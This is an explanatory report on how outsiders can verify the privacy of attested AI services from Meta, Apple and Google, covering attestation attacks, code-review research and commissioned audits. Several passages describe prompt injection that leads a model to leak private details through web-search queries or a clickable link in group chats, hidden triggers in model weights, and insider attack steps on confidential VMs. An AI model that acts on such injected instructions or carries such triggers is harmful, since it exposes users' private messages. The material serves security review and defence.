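Meta's threat model excludes attacks on the attestation method, on the assumption that they would require collusion with the hardware vendors. Shen and Qin carried out such an attack on Milan processors without that collusion. Their result shows that the assumption can fail, but not that Private Processing is vulnerable, which depends on which processors Meta uses and how it controls access to them.

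Apple addresses this kind of risk directly by requiring attestation to rest on two independent vendors. An attacker who extracted one vendor's secret would still have to get past the other vendor's check. The rule does not protect against a bug in genuine firmware, because a machine with such a bug would pass both checks. To reduce that risk, Apple also adds its own layers of protection around the confidential computing hardware. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) says that the host software Google built with Apple is open source, which should let reviewers read one more layer.

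### Model weights and system prompts

Even if a model's weights were published, reviewers could not read them the way they read code. Weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts until the model gives useful answers. In a program, a reviewer can find the instruction that opens a network connection and work out when it runs. No individual weight corresponds to such an instruction, so a reviewer could not tell from reading the complete file how the model would respond to a particular message.

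Reviewers can run the model and watch what it does, but they learn mainly about the inputs they try. If someone had trained the model to behave differently when a rare phrase appeared, ordinary tests would probably miss it. Publication would still help, because many more people could run many more tests.

Meta's white paper describes its private artifacts as a "minimal set" and gives no reason for withholding them. Meta probably withholds the weights because they are commercially valuable. It may also want to avoid helping people write messages that get around its system prompts, the standing instructions the model receives with each request.

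Meta says the private set contains no code or executables. Consistent with this, it loads models in a format that stores only numbers, so an attacker can't hide a program in a model file and have it run when the server opens the file. Meta also records the hashes of its models and prompts in the transparency log, so outsiders can tell when they change but not how.

The white paper's list of logged items includes an "LLM runtime kernel cache", but Meta does not say whether researchers can inspect it. In this kind of software, kernels are small programs that run on the graphics chip, and a cache usually holds compiled copies of them. If Meta's cache does too, it contains executable code, and Meta's rule would require it to be open to researchers.

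Meta's assurance addresses most of the privacy concern for a feature that only summarises messages. A model with a hidden fault could write a misleading summary, but it could not send the messages anywhere by itself. The surrounding program controls where the output goes, and accepted researchers can inspect that program's binary.

The model can send information out through web search. When a question appears to need current information, the model writes a search query based on the user's prompt and the conversation. The query leaves the TEE unencrypted and passes through Meta's ordinary servers to a search company. Meta allows up to five queries per prompt, each up to 100 characters long, so one prompt could send out 500 characters, enough for a home address, a phone number and a few sentences from a private message.

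The model might include such details by mistake, or an attacker might make it do so through prompt injection, hiding instructions in text the model will read, such as an incoming message. Meta says in its table of threats that prompt injection exposes nothing to outside parties because features built on Private Processing share no data with anyone else. That does not fit the white paper's account of web search, where Meta gives prompt injection as a reason for limiting the number of queries.

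Meta does not attach the user's identity to a search query, although the words themselves might reveal it, and users can turn web search off. Meta also says that the model and its prompts are designed to put as little information as possible into each search, but outsiders cannot inspect either. A reviewer could therefore confirm that every program in the CVM works correctly and still not know what the model will put in a query.

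The same problem arises wherever a model can use tools. Apple sends some of its most demanding work to Google's data centres, including tasks where the model calls other software. Publishing all the binaries will let reviewers see which tools the model can reach and what limits the code places on them, but reviewers will still have to run experiments to learn what the model passes to those tools.

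Review under a confidentiality agreement, which Meta was planning for its models and prompts in 2025, could cover part of this gap. It would be very useful for the prompts, because they are ordinary text and a reviewer could check whether they tell the model to leave names and numbers out of its searches. To test the weights, the reviewer would have to plant private details and hidden instructions in test conversations and count how often the details appeared in the search queries. WhatsApp users can try a small version of this test, because the app shows them the exact text of each search.

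## What theory and experiments say about how much code review finds

Two arguments support publishing the code of an attested service. The discovery argument is that more readers will find more flaws, which leads to safer software. The deterrence argument is that an operator will not ship a backdoor if it stays on record for anyone to find later. The discovery argument depends on how much reviewers find. Researchers have measured this for ordinary software, but none of their studies tested an attested AI service.

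### More readers, more finds

The best-known statement of the discovery argument comes from the programmer Eric Raymond, who wrote in *Release Early, Release Often* that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". Raymond named this Linus's Law, after Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux. In its strongest form, the argument doesn't require any reader to be especially good. People know different things, so a flaw that one reader would miss may be obvious to another.

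Torvalds accepted the idea with a correction. He told Raymond that one person usually finds a problem and another understands it, and that finding it is harder.

The argument fails if nobody looks at the code. Jim Zemlin, then head of the Linux Foundation, said of the major open-source flaws of 2014 that "the eyeballs weren't really looking". One of those flaws, Heartbleed, was a missing length check in the encryption library OpenSSL that let attackers read the memory of a large share of the world's web servers. The faulty version came out in March 2012, and its source code was public from the start. The flaw became public in April 2014, after a Google engineer and a team at the security firm Codenomicon had found it independently. Nobody had reported it for two years, and then two groups found it close together, which suggests that it was not especially hard to see.

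### How many reviewers it takes

If each reviewer independently has a probability p of finding a given flaw, the probability that all n reviewers miss it is (1 − p)^n. The first two rows of the table use this formula. In the third row, half the flaws are fairly easy to find and half are very hard, but a single reviewer still finds 30% of them on average.

| Chance that one reviewer finds a flaw | Missed by 1 reviewer | Missed by all 4 | Missed by all 10 |
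|---|---|---|---|
| 10% for every flaw | 90% | 66% | 35% |
| 30% for every flaw | 70% | 24% | 3% |
| 55% for half the flaws, 5% for the rest | 70% | 43% | 30% |

If each reviewer independently has a 10% chance of finding a flaw, an operator needs 29 reviewers for a 95% chance of catching it. If each has a 30% chance, the operator needs only nine, so using better reviewers can replace adding many more.

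In the third row, where flaws differ in difficulty, ten reviewers miss 30% of the flaws, ten times as many as the simple formula predicts from the same average. The first few reviewers find most of the easy flaws, and later reviewers mostly find the same ones again.

Shared assumptions have a similar effect. If every reviewer believes that the measurement covers everything a machine loads, none of them will look for configuration files that load after the measurement, which was the flaw Trail of Bits found in WhatsApp's service. If shared assumptions hide a fraction c of flaws from every reviewer, the share that all n reviewers miss is c + (1 − c)(1 − p)^n, which never falls below c. With c at 10% and p at 0.3, ten reviewers miss about 13% of flaws instead of 3%.

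If a flaw is visible only in the source code of a closed component, p is zero for every outsider, so adding more outsiders does not raise the chance of finding it.

### Deterrence needs only one find

Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues argue that transparency logs deter misconduct. This argument requires much less of reviewers, because the possibility that they could find a problem at any later time is enough to deter it.

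Suppose an operator would gain G from a backdoor and lose L if someone exposed it, and that the chance of exposure is Q. The operator should expect a net loss whenever Q × L is greater than G. If ten independent reviewers each have a 10% chance of finding a given flaw (p = 0.1), Q is 65%. That is poor protection against mistakes, since about a third of them survive. But it is a strong deterrent, because G would have to be almost two-thirds of L before the backdoor was worth planting.

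An operator who hides a backdoor also risks having it found by tools developed later. *S3C2 Summit 2024-09* (2025), a report on a meeting of industry security practitioners, describes human review as the usual defence against malicious code changes, since no reliable automated method existed, and calls it error-prone. Less than two years later, *Not In My Git Yard* (2026) introduced Lily, a tool that detects backdoors in open-source projects. Lily caught 90% of them when checking individual changes and 83% when checking whole releases. A backdoor hidden in 2024, when the operator expected only people to look for it, could now be found by software that searches old releases. This works only if someone has kept the code, because the log contains just a hash.

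People would still have to check the results. Lily raised false alarms on 4.3% of harmless releases. At that rate, a service with weekly releases would get about two a year.

Deterrence does not prevent honest mistakes, and late discovery does not recover leaked data. A careful operator could also disguise the backdoor as a mistake. A missing length check like the one behind Heartbleed looks the same whether the programmer forgot it or left it out on purpose, so the operator could apologise, fix it and lose much less than L.

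The person who adds a backdoor may not work for the operator. In 2024 a contributor using the name Jia Tan put one into xz, a compression program included in most versions of Linux. *Beneath the Mask* (2025) describes how the attacker spent a long time earning trust through legitimate-looking contributions, most of which are still in the source code. When the backdoor was exposed, the attacker lost only an invented name. Attested services run a lot of shared open-source software, and the fear of exposure that restrains Apple or Meta does not restrain a stranger who contributes to it.

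The xz backdoor went unnoticed for about five weeks after its first release. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it while investigating why remote logins to a test machine had become slow. Part of the malicious code was in the packaged release but not in the public repository, so someone who read only the repository would have missed it. Rebuilding the package from the repository and comparing it with the release would have revealed a difference, and reproducible builds make that check practical.

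### Experiments with human reviewers

Researchers measure p directly by giving people code with known flaws and counting how many they find. In an experiment published in 2013, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities of three common types. No developer found all seven. More experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so an operator that wants thorough reviewers should expect to spend time dismissing false reports.

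How much reviewers find depends heavily on what they think they are looking for. In *Less is More* (2022), Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues asked 150 people, most of them professional software engineers, to review 160 lines of Java that handled user registration. The code contained two flaws. It protected passwords with MD5, an outdated algorithm, and it wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file whenever a database error occurred.

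The researchers gave 33 participants no special instructions and told 41 others to look for security problems. The rest received the same security instructions and a checklist.

| Flaw | Found without instructions | Found when told to look for security problems |
|---|---|---|
| Password written to the log | 3% (1 of 33) | 46% (19 of 41) |
| Outdated algorithm | 21% (7 of 33) | 61% (25 of 41) |

The checklists made no significant further difference, even a short one that the researchers had tailored to this code and these flaws.

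The logging flaw closely resembles the one Apple warned about when it announced Private Cloud Compute. The only uninstructed participant who found it worked at a bank that sent staff warnings about sensitive data in logs. If the formula holds, about 20 uninstructed reviewers would be needed to match one who had been told to think about security. This estimate is rough because it is based on a single find among 33 people, but the gap is too large to be due to chance.

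Uninstructed participants who missed the logging flaw most often said they had focused on something other than security. One had been thinking about structure and readability. Another, who missed the outdated algorithm, assumed that somebody else would do a separate security assessment, and if every reader assumes this, a program can be widely read without getting a security review.

In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, many developers who had missed a common vulnerability found it once they learned the code contained one. They also did much better when the code made it easy to see how an attack would work. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) describes similar behaviour among people who program with AI assistants. In 14 coding sessions, only two participants caught a security problem that nobody had pointed out, one of them by asking the assistant whether there were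 any other concerns.

Compulsory review also misses security defects. Chromium OS, Google's operating system for laptops, requires developers to review each other's changes, yet *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) identifies 239 security defects that got through. One reason may be that reviewers rarely discuss security. *SeRe* (2026) cites a study of Chromium, the related browser project, in which only 1% of review comments were about security.

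### Head counts in large projects

Other researchers have looked for a relationship between the number of people who work on a file and its later vulnerabilities. Andrew Meneely and Laurie Williams first published such a result for the Linux kernel in 2009. Meneely's 2011 dissertation, *Investigating the Relationship between Developer Collaboration and Software Security*, extended it to the programming language PHP and the network tool Wireshark.

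The kernel study covered 10,454 files that 557 developers had changed in the 16 months before a release. Meneely found that 44.4% of the files changed by nine or more developers later needed a security fix, compared with 2.9% of the others. In all three projects, vulnerable files had more developers on average than the rest.

This finding does not necessarily contradict Linus's Law, because Meneely counted people who had changed a file, while the law concerns people who read it. Important and complicated files attract more changes, and probably more attention from people looking for flaws, so cause and effect are hard to separate. Another of Meneely's measures fits Raymond's view better. Files that linked otherwise separate groups of developers were more likely to be vulnerable, which suggests that it helps when people who work on the same code also work together elsewhere.

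A later study of 159,254 code reviews in Chromium counted the reviewers of each file. Files with more reviewers were again more likely to be vulnerable, even after the researchers controlled for file size. Developers may well ask more people to review code they already consider risky. Files were less likely to be vulnerable if their reviewers had taken part in earlier reviews that fixed vulnerabilities.

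*SeRe* also summarises Thompson and Wagner's analysis of 3,126 open-source projects, which found fewer vulnerabilities in projects with thorough review but little association with the number of reviewers. All these results are correlations, so they don't show what would happen if a project added a reviewer. They fit the arithmetic, in which a few reviewers with a high p do better than many with a low one.

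### AI reviewers and their shared blind spots

AI models make it cheap to add reviewers. They also make it possible to test whether reviewers fail independently, because many models can review the same code. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, using 265 vulnerabilities from nine large projects, including Firefox and OpenSSL. They gave each model the original change that introduced the vulnerability and the rest of the code, but no hint about what was wrong. A model got credit only if it explained the cause of the flaw. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the models tested, graded all the answers, including its own, and people checked a sample of its verdicts. A second grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached a different verdict on Opus 5.5's own answers for only seven flaws.

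The eight models found between 32.5% and 78.1% of the flaws. Grok 4.6 did best, though three others did not differ significantly from it. These rates are high compared with those of people in the earlier experiments, but the tasks were too different to compare directly.

If the eight models had failed independently, multiplying their miss rates would give an expected total of about 0.05 flaws, out of 265, missed by all eight. The actual total was 23. The best four models together missed 24, and the other four caught only one of those.

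The formula can't show how much of this comes from shared training and how much from the difficulty of those 23 flaws. Either way, models after the first few add almost nothing for someone who relies on the reviews.

In 68% of the misses, the model reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw but explained it wrongly. For example, a nine-line change to the download tool curl left a pointer to memory that the program had already released. All eight models reported something in that file, but several described a different problem, such as memory that the program never released. A developer who fixed only the reported problem could leave the real one in place. People make the same kind of mistake, as teemoon did with NEAR AI's control routes.

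Smaller experiments also found shared errors. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) tested five models on 150 code samples and reports that in 19 of the samples, no model found anything. Combining two models' findings added false alarms but hardly any new bugs. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) examines a related question, whether programs written by different models fail on different inputs. Twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems, and the programs often failed on the same inputs. Letting the programs vote on the answer gave less than half the improvement expected if they had failed independently.

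Different models share fewer errors than repeated runs of one model. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text. Two reviews by the model that had written the material found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7%. Part of the gain may have come from using a better second model, since two reviews by the strongest outside model did about as well as the mixed pair. Song also had to discard some records of doubtful origin, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

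Models can also agree on a wrong answer because they haven't been told what the code is for. In one test in *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), a function used the wrong method to estimate a rate between two known values. An AI model reviewed it five times without the specification. Each time, it raised an irrelevant point about sorting and declared the function correct. The code did what it appeared to do, so finding the error required knowing the intended method.

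A better reviewer helped more than extra reviewers did. Yang and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-6 sol caught 58 flaws that its predecessor, GPT-5.6 sol, had missed, and missed only four that the predecessor had caught. Running a model inside security-review tools had mixed results. With Anthropic's set of tools, Claude Opus 5.5 found six of the flaws that all eight models had missed, but each of those six reports contained more than a dozen findings, which a developer would have had to read through to reach the right one. GPT-5.6 sol found fewer flaws with OpenAI's equivalent tool, mainly because it more often reported nothing.

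### Applying the results to attested services

These percentages don't carry over to attested services. Braz's participants read 160 lines, and Yang and colleagues used changes of at most 2,000 lines each. An attested service's trusted computing base includes an operating system kernel and firmware, which are far larger. The experiments also gave reviewers source code, while outsiders who examine Apple's or Meta's service work mainly from binaries. Working from binaries probably lowers p, but these experiments don't show by how much.

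Flaws that involve several parts of a system may be the hardest to find. In Yang and colleagues' test, the models found about seven in ten flaws whose cause lay in a single file, but fewer than four in ten when the cause was spread over five or more. The attack on NEAR AI combined weaknesses in a configuration file, SGLang and the company's own proxy, so a reviewer who understood only one of them would not have seen it.

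The effect of instructions should carry over, because it depends on how people direct their attention. Someone who sets out to test a privacy promise resembles Braz's instructed participants. Most people who read the code of Linux, vLLM or SGLang want to use or extend it, which makes them more like the uninstructed participants. An operator that counts all these readers as reviewers of its service will greatly overestimate how much they are likely to find.

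Unlike the makers of much ordinary software, operators of attested services publish specific promises. A reviewer who knows that no prompt may reach a log, or that every program must be in the measurement, has something definite to check the code against. Operators can therefore help reviewers by stating exactly what each component must never do. But the promises can also narrow people's attention, because reviewers who all work from the operator's description of the threats may all overlook whatever it leaves out.

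Independence between reviewers is likely to be as hard to achieve for attested services as it was in the experiments. These reviewers read the same white papers and increasingly use the same few AI models, and several missed the same flaw at the reseller Venice. An operator with money for one more review would probably gain most from a reviewer who works differently from the previous ones, for example by attacking a running system after others have read its source code.

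## Audits that operators commission

An operator that commissions an audit chooses the firm and decides what it examines and whether anyone else may read the result. The auditors usually get the source code and can question the engineers who wrote it. Two audits of Meta's Private Processing are public, as is one of Google's Private AI Compute. The firm zkSecurity has also audited dstack, the framework behind NEAR AI and Phala. Apple has published a different kind of check, a series of examinations of how it prepares its servers.

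### Scope, access and effort

Meta hired two firms to audit Private Processing in early 2025, before it launched. One of them, Trail of Bits, assigned six consultants, who worked a total of 12 engineer-weeks from 3 to 28 February. They spent two of those weeks on the design, six on Meta's infrastructure and four on the code that summarises users' chats. They assumed that the attackers worked at Meta and had physical access to the servers. Besides reading the source code, they started the CVMs under hypervisors they had altered to misbehave, and repeatedly sent malformed data across the boundary between host and CVM.

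The team did not examine AMD's or Nvidia's firmware, Fastly's relay, or Cloudflare's log service. It tried no physical attacks, skipped features Meta had not finished, and did not fully analyse the open-source software that ran the model.

In NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) on the same service, Bakos Lang and colleagues report that specialists in cryptography, hardware and AI worked 115 person-days on the review, nearly twice as many as Trail of Bits. Meta gave them seven promises to test, including that the service keeps no user data after a request and that an attacker cannot single out one user. The reviewers also left out third-party services and the many software packages Meta's code depends on.

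Google hired NCC Group in the spring of 2025. Ten consultants spent 100 person-days on the work, according to NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025). *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) divides the total into 21 days on the architecture, 64 on selected components and 15 on preparing a public summary.

| Review | Period of work | Effort | Access | Findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
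| Trail of Bits, Private Processing | February 2025; fix reviews in April and May | 12 engineer-weeks, plus 5 engineer-days on fixes | Full source, internal documents, running machines | 28, of which 8 high severity |
| NCC Group, Private Processing | First half of 2025 | 115 person-days | Snapshots of two code repositories, some testing | 21, of which 3 medium risk and none high |
| NCC Group, Private AI Compute | April to September 2025 | 100 person-days | Documents and pointers to code for selected components | Several, including some in the relay and the attestation library |

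### Four flaws that left the attestation valid

Trail of Bits selected four findings to explain in its April 2026 article. In each case a phone would have checked the attestation, found nothing wrong and sent the user's messages.

Two of the flaws involved data that the CVM loaded without measuring it. The host gave each CVM a disk image holding settings, certificates and log proofs, and the measurement did not cover this disk. Trail of Bits describes how a Meta engineer with access to the host could have exploited it:

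1. The engineer puts a malicious program on the disk image and names it evil.json, so that it looks like a log proof.
2. In a settings file on the same disk, the engineer sets LD_PRELOAD, a Linux variable that makes programs load a chosen file as they start.
3. The CVM boots. Its measured software is genuine, so the chip signs the expected measurement.
4. A start-up script copies both files into the CVM, because their names match the ones it expects.
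5. A service that reads the settings file starts and loads evil.json with full privileges. The malicious program then replaces the main service with a copy that sends users' data out through the logs.

Meta now accepts only a fixed list of variables from this file. Each value can have at most 50 characters, all of them letters, digits, dots, underscores or dashes. An attacker can no longer set LD_PRELOAD, and even if they could, they could not set it to a file path, because a path needs a slash.

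The other unmeasured input was the set of ACPI hardware tables that the hypervisor supplies to the CVM. These tables can contain small programs, which Linux runs as it boots. The auditors created a table for a nonexistent device, with a start-up routine that wrote a recognisable number to an address in the CVM's memory. They loaded the table through an ordinary option of QEMU, the hypervisor Meta used, and found the number at that address after the CVM booted.

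An attacker could have used the same method to read messages or encryption keys. The hash did not change because it covers only the CVM's initial memory, and the tables arrive later. Meta has since added a digest of the expected tables to the measured software, and the boot program rejects tables that do not match it.

The remaining two flaws were in the checks on the phone. AMD issues a certificate for each of a chip's signing keys, stating which firmware version the key belongs to. The attestation also contains a version number that the firmware fills in itself. WhatsApp checked only this self-reported number against its minimum version.

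An attacker could therefore have taken a chip with old firmware and used a published flaw to run altered firmware on it. The altered firmware could have signed a statement containing WhatsApp's genuine measurement, the attacker's encryption key and the newest version number. The signature and the certificate would both have been valid. The certificate would have named the old version, but the phone never compared that version with the one in the statement.

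WhatsApp now makes that comparison, which stops an attacker who has only an old version's key but not one who has extracted a chip's root secret, as Shen and Qin did.

The fourth flaw let an attacker reuse an attestation. At the time of the audit, phones did not require the attestation to include a random number of their own, so they would accept an old one. In the auditors' example, dishonest Meta engineers buy an ordinary AMD processor, run the genuine WhatsApp software on it and steal its private key by tampering with the memory. They then install a program inside Meta's network, between the phones and the real servers. The program presents the saved attestation, decrypts each request, records it and passes it on. One successful theft would have given them lasting access, even without the AMD chip. Meta fixed this by including the phone's random number in every attestation.

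Trail of Bits thinks negative testing, which means deliberately giving components bad input, could have caught many of the problems it found. In one such test, the auditors changed a private file so that it no longer matched its log entry. The CVM's checking program detected the mismatch and printed an error, but the main service started anyway.

### What Meta fixed and what it left

Meta fixed 16 of the 28 issues before launch, partly fixed four and left eight unfixed. It fixed all four medium-severity issues and six of the eight high-severity issues, and partly fixed the other two high-severity issues. The eight it left unfixed were all of low or informational severity, and Trail of Bits published Meta's reason for leaving each one. Trail of Bits checked the changes itself rather than relying on Meta's description.

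| Issue left open | Severity | Meta's reason |
|---|---|---|
| The timing and origin of requests could narrow down who sent them | Informational | Hard to exploit once many people use the service; changes planned |
| The app could log sensitive data | Low | Code review and data minimisation reduce the risk |
| Other data about users could help an insider target them | Informational | No evidence that these logs allow it |
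| A future quantum computer could decrypt traffic recorded today | Informational | WhatsApp is moving to resistant encryption |
| The length of an encrypted reply can reveal something about it | Low | A sophisticated attack would gain very little |
| Hashes of private files leave out the file names | Low | Private files cannot run code |
| Patterns of memory access could reveal words in a message | Informational | Meta will follow the research and keep hardening the system |
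| The log depends on Cloudflare's honesty | Informational | An attack would need two companies to cooperate |

The file-name issue matters for anyone who reviews Meta's models or system prompts under a confidentiality agreement. Meta computes the log entry from the files' contents, ordered by file name, but leaves out the names themselves. An insider could include an extra file that the CVM ignores and that reviewers therefore skim. Later, the insider could rename the files, keeping their order, so that the CVM loads the extra file instead of the real one and the log entry still matches. Meta's answer addresses hidden programs, but an insider could swap one prompt for another without using a program. Meta also pointed to its internal code review and access controls, which outsiders cannot check.

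One partly fixed issue is an old version of the encryption library OpenSSL, which Meta kept because the newest version slowed the service down and the auditors had found no practical attack. Another concerns the link between attestations and Meta's own processors. Meta's list of authorised servers does not establish where a processor came from or whether anyone had tampered with it.

The most persistent problem was that outsiders could not reproduce the CVM images. Trail of Bits rated this high severity even though it is not a bug in the running system. The team judged Meta's log by the standard of "eventual transparency", under which malicious code may get into a release as long as somebody is likely to discover it eventually. They concluded that the original build process failed this standard because a single engineer could have added code that even Meta's security staff would probably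 never find.

Their example uses the boot program, which Meta's staff compiled by hand and kept in internal storage. This program checks the 32-byte hash of each file it loads next. An engineer replaces it with a version that compares only the first four bytes of each hash. Nobody can forge a file that matches all 32 bytes, but four bytes have only about 4.3 billion possible values, few enough for a computer to search. The altered program passes every ordinary test, and its measurement enters the public log as part of a legitimate update. The engineer can then boot a machine with a forged file system that gives full control of the machine.

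Meta's automated builds now make its own staff much more likely to notice such a switch. Outsiders still cannot reproduce the images, so they would have to find the altered instruction in the binary.

### Findings that the two firms share

Comparing the two lists of findings on WhatsApp gives some idea of how much each team missed. Seven issues appear in both.

| Shared issue | Trail of Bits severity | NCC Group risk |
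|---|---|---|
| Meta supplied the keys for relay traffic and could have given each user a different one | Medium | Medium |
| Phones accepted log entries of any age | Informational | Medium |
| Phones trusted the firmware's self-reported version | High | Low |
| Phones accepted entries from any of Meta's logs at Cloudflare | High | Low |
| Phones accepted attestations from any AMD chip of the right type | High | Low |
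| An unmeasured file set variables inside the CVM | High | Low |
| The length of encrypted messages could reveal information | Low | Informational |

The ratings differ partly because the firms use different scales. NCC Group combines the impact of a flaw with the difficulty of exploiting it, while Trail of Bits rates the two separately. For three of the four issues where their ratings seem furthest apart, Bakos Lang and colleagues also rated the impact as high.

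NCC Group and Trail of Bits examined the same unmeasured file in the start-up process but disagreed about it. NCC Group noticed that it contained network addresses and port numbers, which somebody could change without affecting the attestation, and rated the impact as low. Trail of Bits realised that the file could set any variable, including one that loads a malicious program, a more serious attack that NCC Group had missed. Meta's fix restricts both the names and the values of the variables, so it closed the holes that both teams described.

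The firms also saw different dangers in the log check. Cloudflare kept several logs for Meta, and phones did not check which one an entry came from. NCC Group worried that an attacker could redirect a request to another genuine Meta service that handles data less carefully. Trail of Bits pointed out that an engineer could register a malicious image in a test log that nobody monitored.

The overlap gives a rough estimate of the total number of flaws, by a method that ecologists use to count animals. They catch and mark some, release them, catch a second group and see how many already have marks. Here, NCC Group found 7 of the 28 issues on Trail of Bits' list, or a quarter. If it found a quarter of all the issues in the system, its 21 findings imply a total of 84. In general, with m shared findings:

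total = 21 × 28 / m

With m at 7, the estimated total is 84 issues. The firms found 42 different issues between them (21 + 28 − 7), so by this estimate they missed another 42. heise online's *Writing Help* gives a combined figure of 49 vulnerabilities, which counts the shared ones twice.

The result depends heavily on m, the number of matching findings, and deciding whether two findings match takes judgement. NCC Group reported that the CVM made a new key every five minutes but issued certificates valid for a year, so a thief could have used a stolen key for months. This resembles Trail of Bits' finding about reusable attestations, although the cause is different. If the two count as a match, m is 8 and the total falls to about 74. NCC Group also listed missing network links for validating attestations, which may overlap with Trail of Bits' finding that the CVMs never checked the graphics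 chips' attestations. Counting both pairs as matches lowers the total to about 65.

The method also assumes that both teams searched the same system and that each had an equal chance of finding every flaw, but neither assumption holds. NCC Group reported two problems with the log filter, which Trail of Bits had left out of its review. Trail of Bits reported two ways Meta could identify users through the service that issues anonymous credentials, which is not on NCC Group's list of parts reviewed in detail. NCC Group also considered prompt injection by other WhatsApp users, which Trail of Bits treated as out of scope. NCC Group warned that a newcomer to a group chat could send a message with hidden instructions, which might make the summary include a link containing earlier messages that the newcomer could not see. A member who clicked the link would have sent those messages to the newcomer.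 Meta stopped summaries from displaying clickable links.

The estimate is too high if it includes findings that only one team could have made, because they lengthen the lists but can't add to the overlap. Leaving out the five findings of this kind lowers the estimate from 84 to about 67 (18 × 26 / 7). Differences in how hard the flaws are to find make the estimate too low, because both teams tend to find the easy ones, which increases the overlap.

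The firms also divide their findings differently. NCC Group put dozens of recommended kernel settings into a single finding, where another firm might have listed several. Many of the missed issues would probably be minor, as many of the reported ones were. NCC Group found four of the eight issues that Trail of Bits rated as high severity, compared with one in four overall.

The estimate is therefore too rough to show how many flaws remained. But the lists show that neither audit came close to finding everything, even where the teams examined the same parts. NCC Group did not report the flaw in the hardware tables, and Trail of Bits did not report that the phone checked a server's log proof only if the server sent one. A server could have skipped the log by leaving out the proof, and Meta had already noted in a code comment that the exception had to be removed. Meta fixed this flaw by April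 2025.

Meta fixed 16 of NCC Group's 21 findings and accepted the risk of four. The remaining finding was that the system accepted any AMD chip. NCC Group marked it as not fixed while Meta worked on logging its own chips.

### Google's audit

Google excluded two large parts of its service from the audit: the platform that runs protected machines on AMD processors, and the phone apps that use the service. Most of the serious flaws in WhatsApp's system were in the equivalent parts. Trail of Bits found the unmeasured files and tables in Meta's CVM setup, and the other two flaws in its article were in the phone's checks. NCC Group did review the Oak Session library, which sets up the encrypted connection between phone and server, so it saw part of the phone's side. Still, the lack of comparably serious findings does not show that Google's service had fewer flaws.

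The main privacy finding concerned the relay that hides users' internet addresses. Anderson and colleagues reported that an attacker might be able to identify a user from the timing of traffic under particular conditions, but rated this as hard to exploit. A malicious app could also have used up a user's quota of certificates for the relay and locked the user out.

The team found that an attacker could exhaust the memory or other resources of a program that used the session library. The library also did not include a full record of the opening exchange in its calculations. Protocols usually include one so that both sides will notice if somebody alters an earlier message. The team rated the overall risk as low but could not determine how easily an attacker could exploit the omission.

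Google had not finished fixing these problems when the report came out. The company said it was working on two findings about missing limits, one on message queues and the other on the size of attestation data. It described the timing attack as a theoretical risk and argued that traffic from many simultaneous users makes it hard to link a request to a person. It had also filed bugs for some of the team's smaller observations and said it had fixed or was fixing them.

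The most important result of the architecture review was that Google checks the server's attestation on the user's behalf. A phone encrypts its request with a public key built into its software. A Google system called Keystore holds the matching private key and uses it only for servers that present a valid token. Another system, Borg Prime, manages the tasks on Google's internal network and issues the token after checking the server's attestation.

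The team concluded that this protects users well against a rogue employee, and that data could reach outsiders only if Google, "as a whole organization, decides to do so". They considered this remaining risk unavoidable, because Google designs the chips that process the prompts and could always build in a way to extract data. This is a fair point about the hardware, but Google would find it harder to change the software unnoticed if phones or independent experts could check the servers' attestations. Google said it planned to let experts inspect this evidence in a future release.

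### Apple's examination of its provisioning

Apple pays an independent auditor to examine its Private Cloud Compute Provisioning System. The examination covers how Apple sets up its servers, keeps verifying them and protects the information inside them. It follows rules from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, and the published result is a SOC 3 report.

This is an audit of controls, the policies and procedures that a company's staff and systems are supposed to follow. A control might require two people to approve each new server. The auditor tests whether the controls operated effectively throughout a period and does not search the software for flaws. Apple states on its public page that the auditor gives no opinion on its AI services. The examination uses the institute's criteria for security, processing integrity and confidentiality, but not its criteria for privacy.

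Code review cannot rule out that Apple might certify a key from outside its protected machines. An auditor who examines how servers join the service might notice such a key, but users cannot repeat the tests, so they have to trust the auditor's judgement.

Apple publishes a new report every quarter, each covering the previous 12 months, so the examinations continue as the service changes. The first covered the year to July 2025. Apple's page, last updated in July 2026, lists four reports. The latest covers the year to 30 April 2026, which ended before Apple announced that part of the service would run in Google's data centres.

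### How far an audit can be relied on

The auditors of WhatsApp's service had advantages that outsiders lack. Two of the four main flaws that Trail of Bits found were in the phone's checks, and Meta does not publish the WhatsApp app's source code. The auditors could trace a problem to a line of code, test it on Meta's machines and later confirm that the fix worked. Because they did this before launch, Meta could fix the worst flaws before the public used the service. If a bounty hunter or volunteer had found the same flaws after launch, people's messages could already have been exposed.

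The main drawback of an audit is that the software soon changes. After Trail of Bits finished in February, Meta replaced the boot program and the software that runs the model. These changes solved several of the reported problems, but some of the code the team had read was never used to serve users. The team's later visits covered only specific fixes. NCC Group worked for longer and reviewed the new boot program, but it too warned that the code might differ from the version at launch.

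The details of a fix can go out of date within weeks. On 10 April 2025, Bakos Lang and colleagues recorded that phones accepted log entries for up to 90 days. Trail of Bits reviewed the fixes two weeks later and recorded a three-week limit for CVM images.

New features can also undermine an auditor's reasoning. NCC Group concluded that prompt injection was not a serious risk because the model had no access to sensitive functions and the worst result would be a wrong summary. That was reasonable for the service it reviewed, but it no longer applies because the model can now send web searches out of the TEE.

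Trail of Bits recommended narrower follow-up reviews as the system developed, since a full audit of every weekly release would be far too expensive. It would also help if auditors identified exactly which code they had read. Anderson and colleagues name the public version of the Oak Session library that they reviewed, so anyone can compare it with later versions. WhatsApp users, however, cannot match either audit to a release in Cloudflare's log.

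The operator's control over the scope is harder to correct for. Google may have had practical reasons to exclude the phone apps and the AMD platform, but the exclusion left readers without evidence about two very important parts. Operators also influence which audits the public sees. Trail of Bits notes that its report became public at Meta's request, and the public document on Google's service summarises more detailed private reports. An operator could keep an embarrassing audit private, so the published ones may give too favourable a picture.

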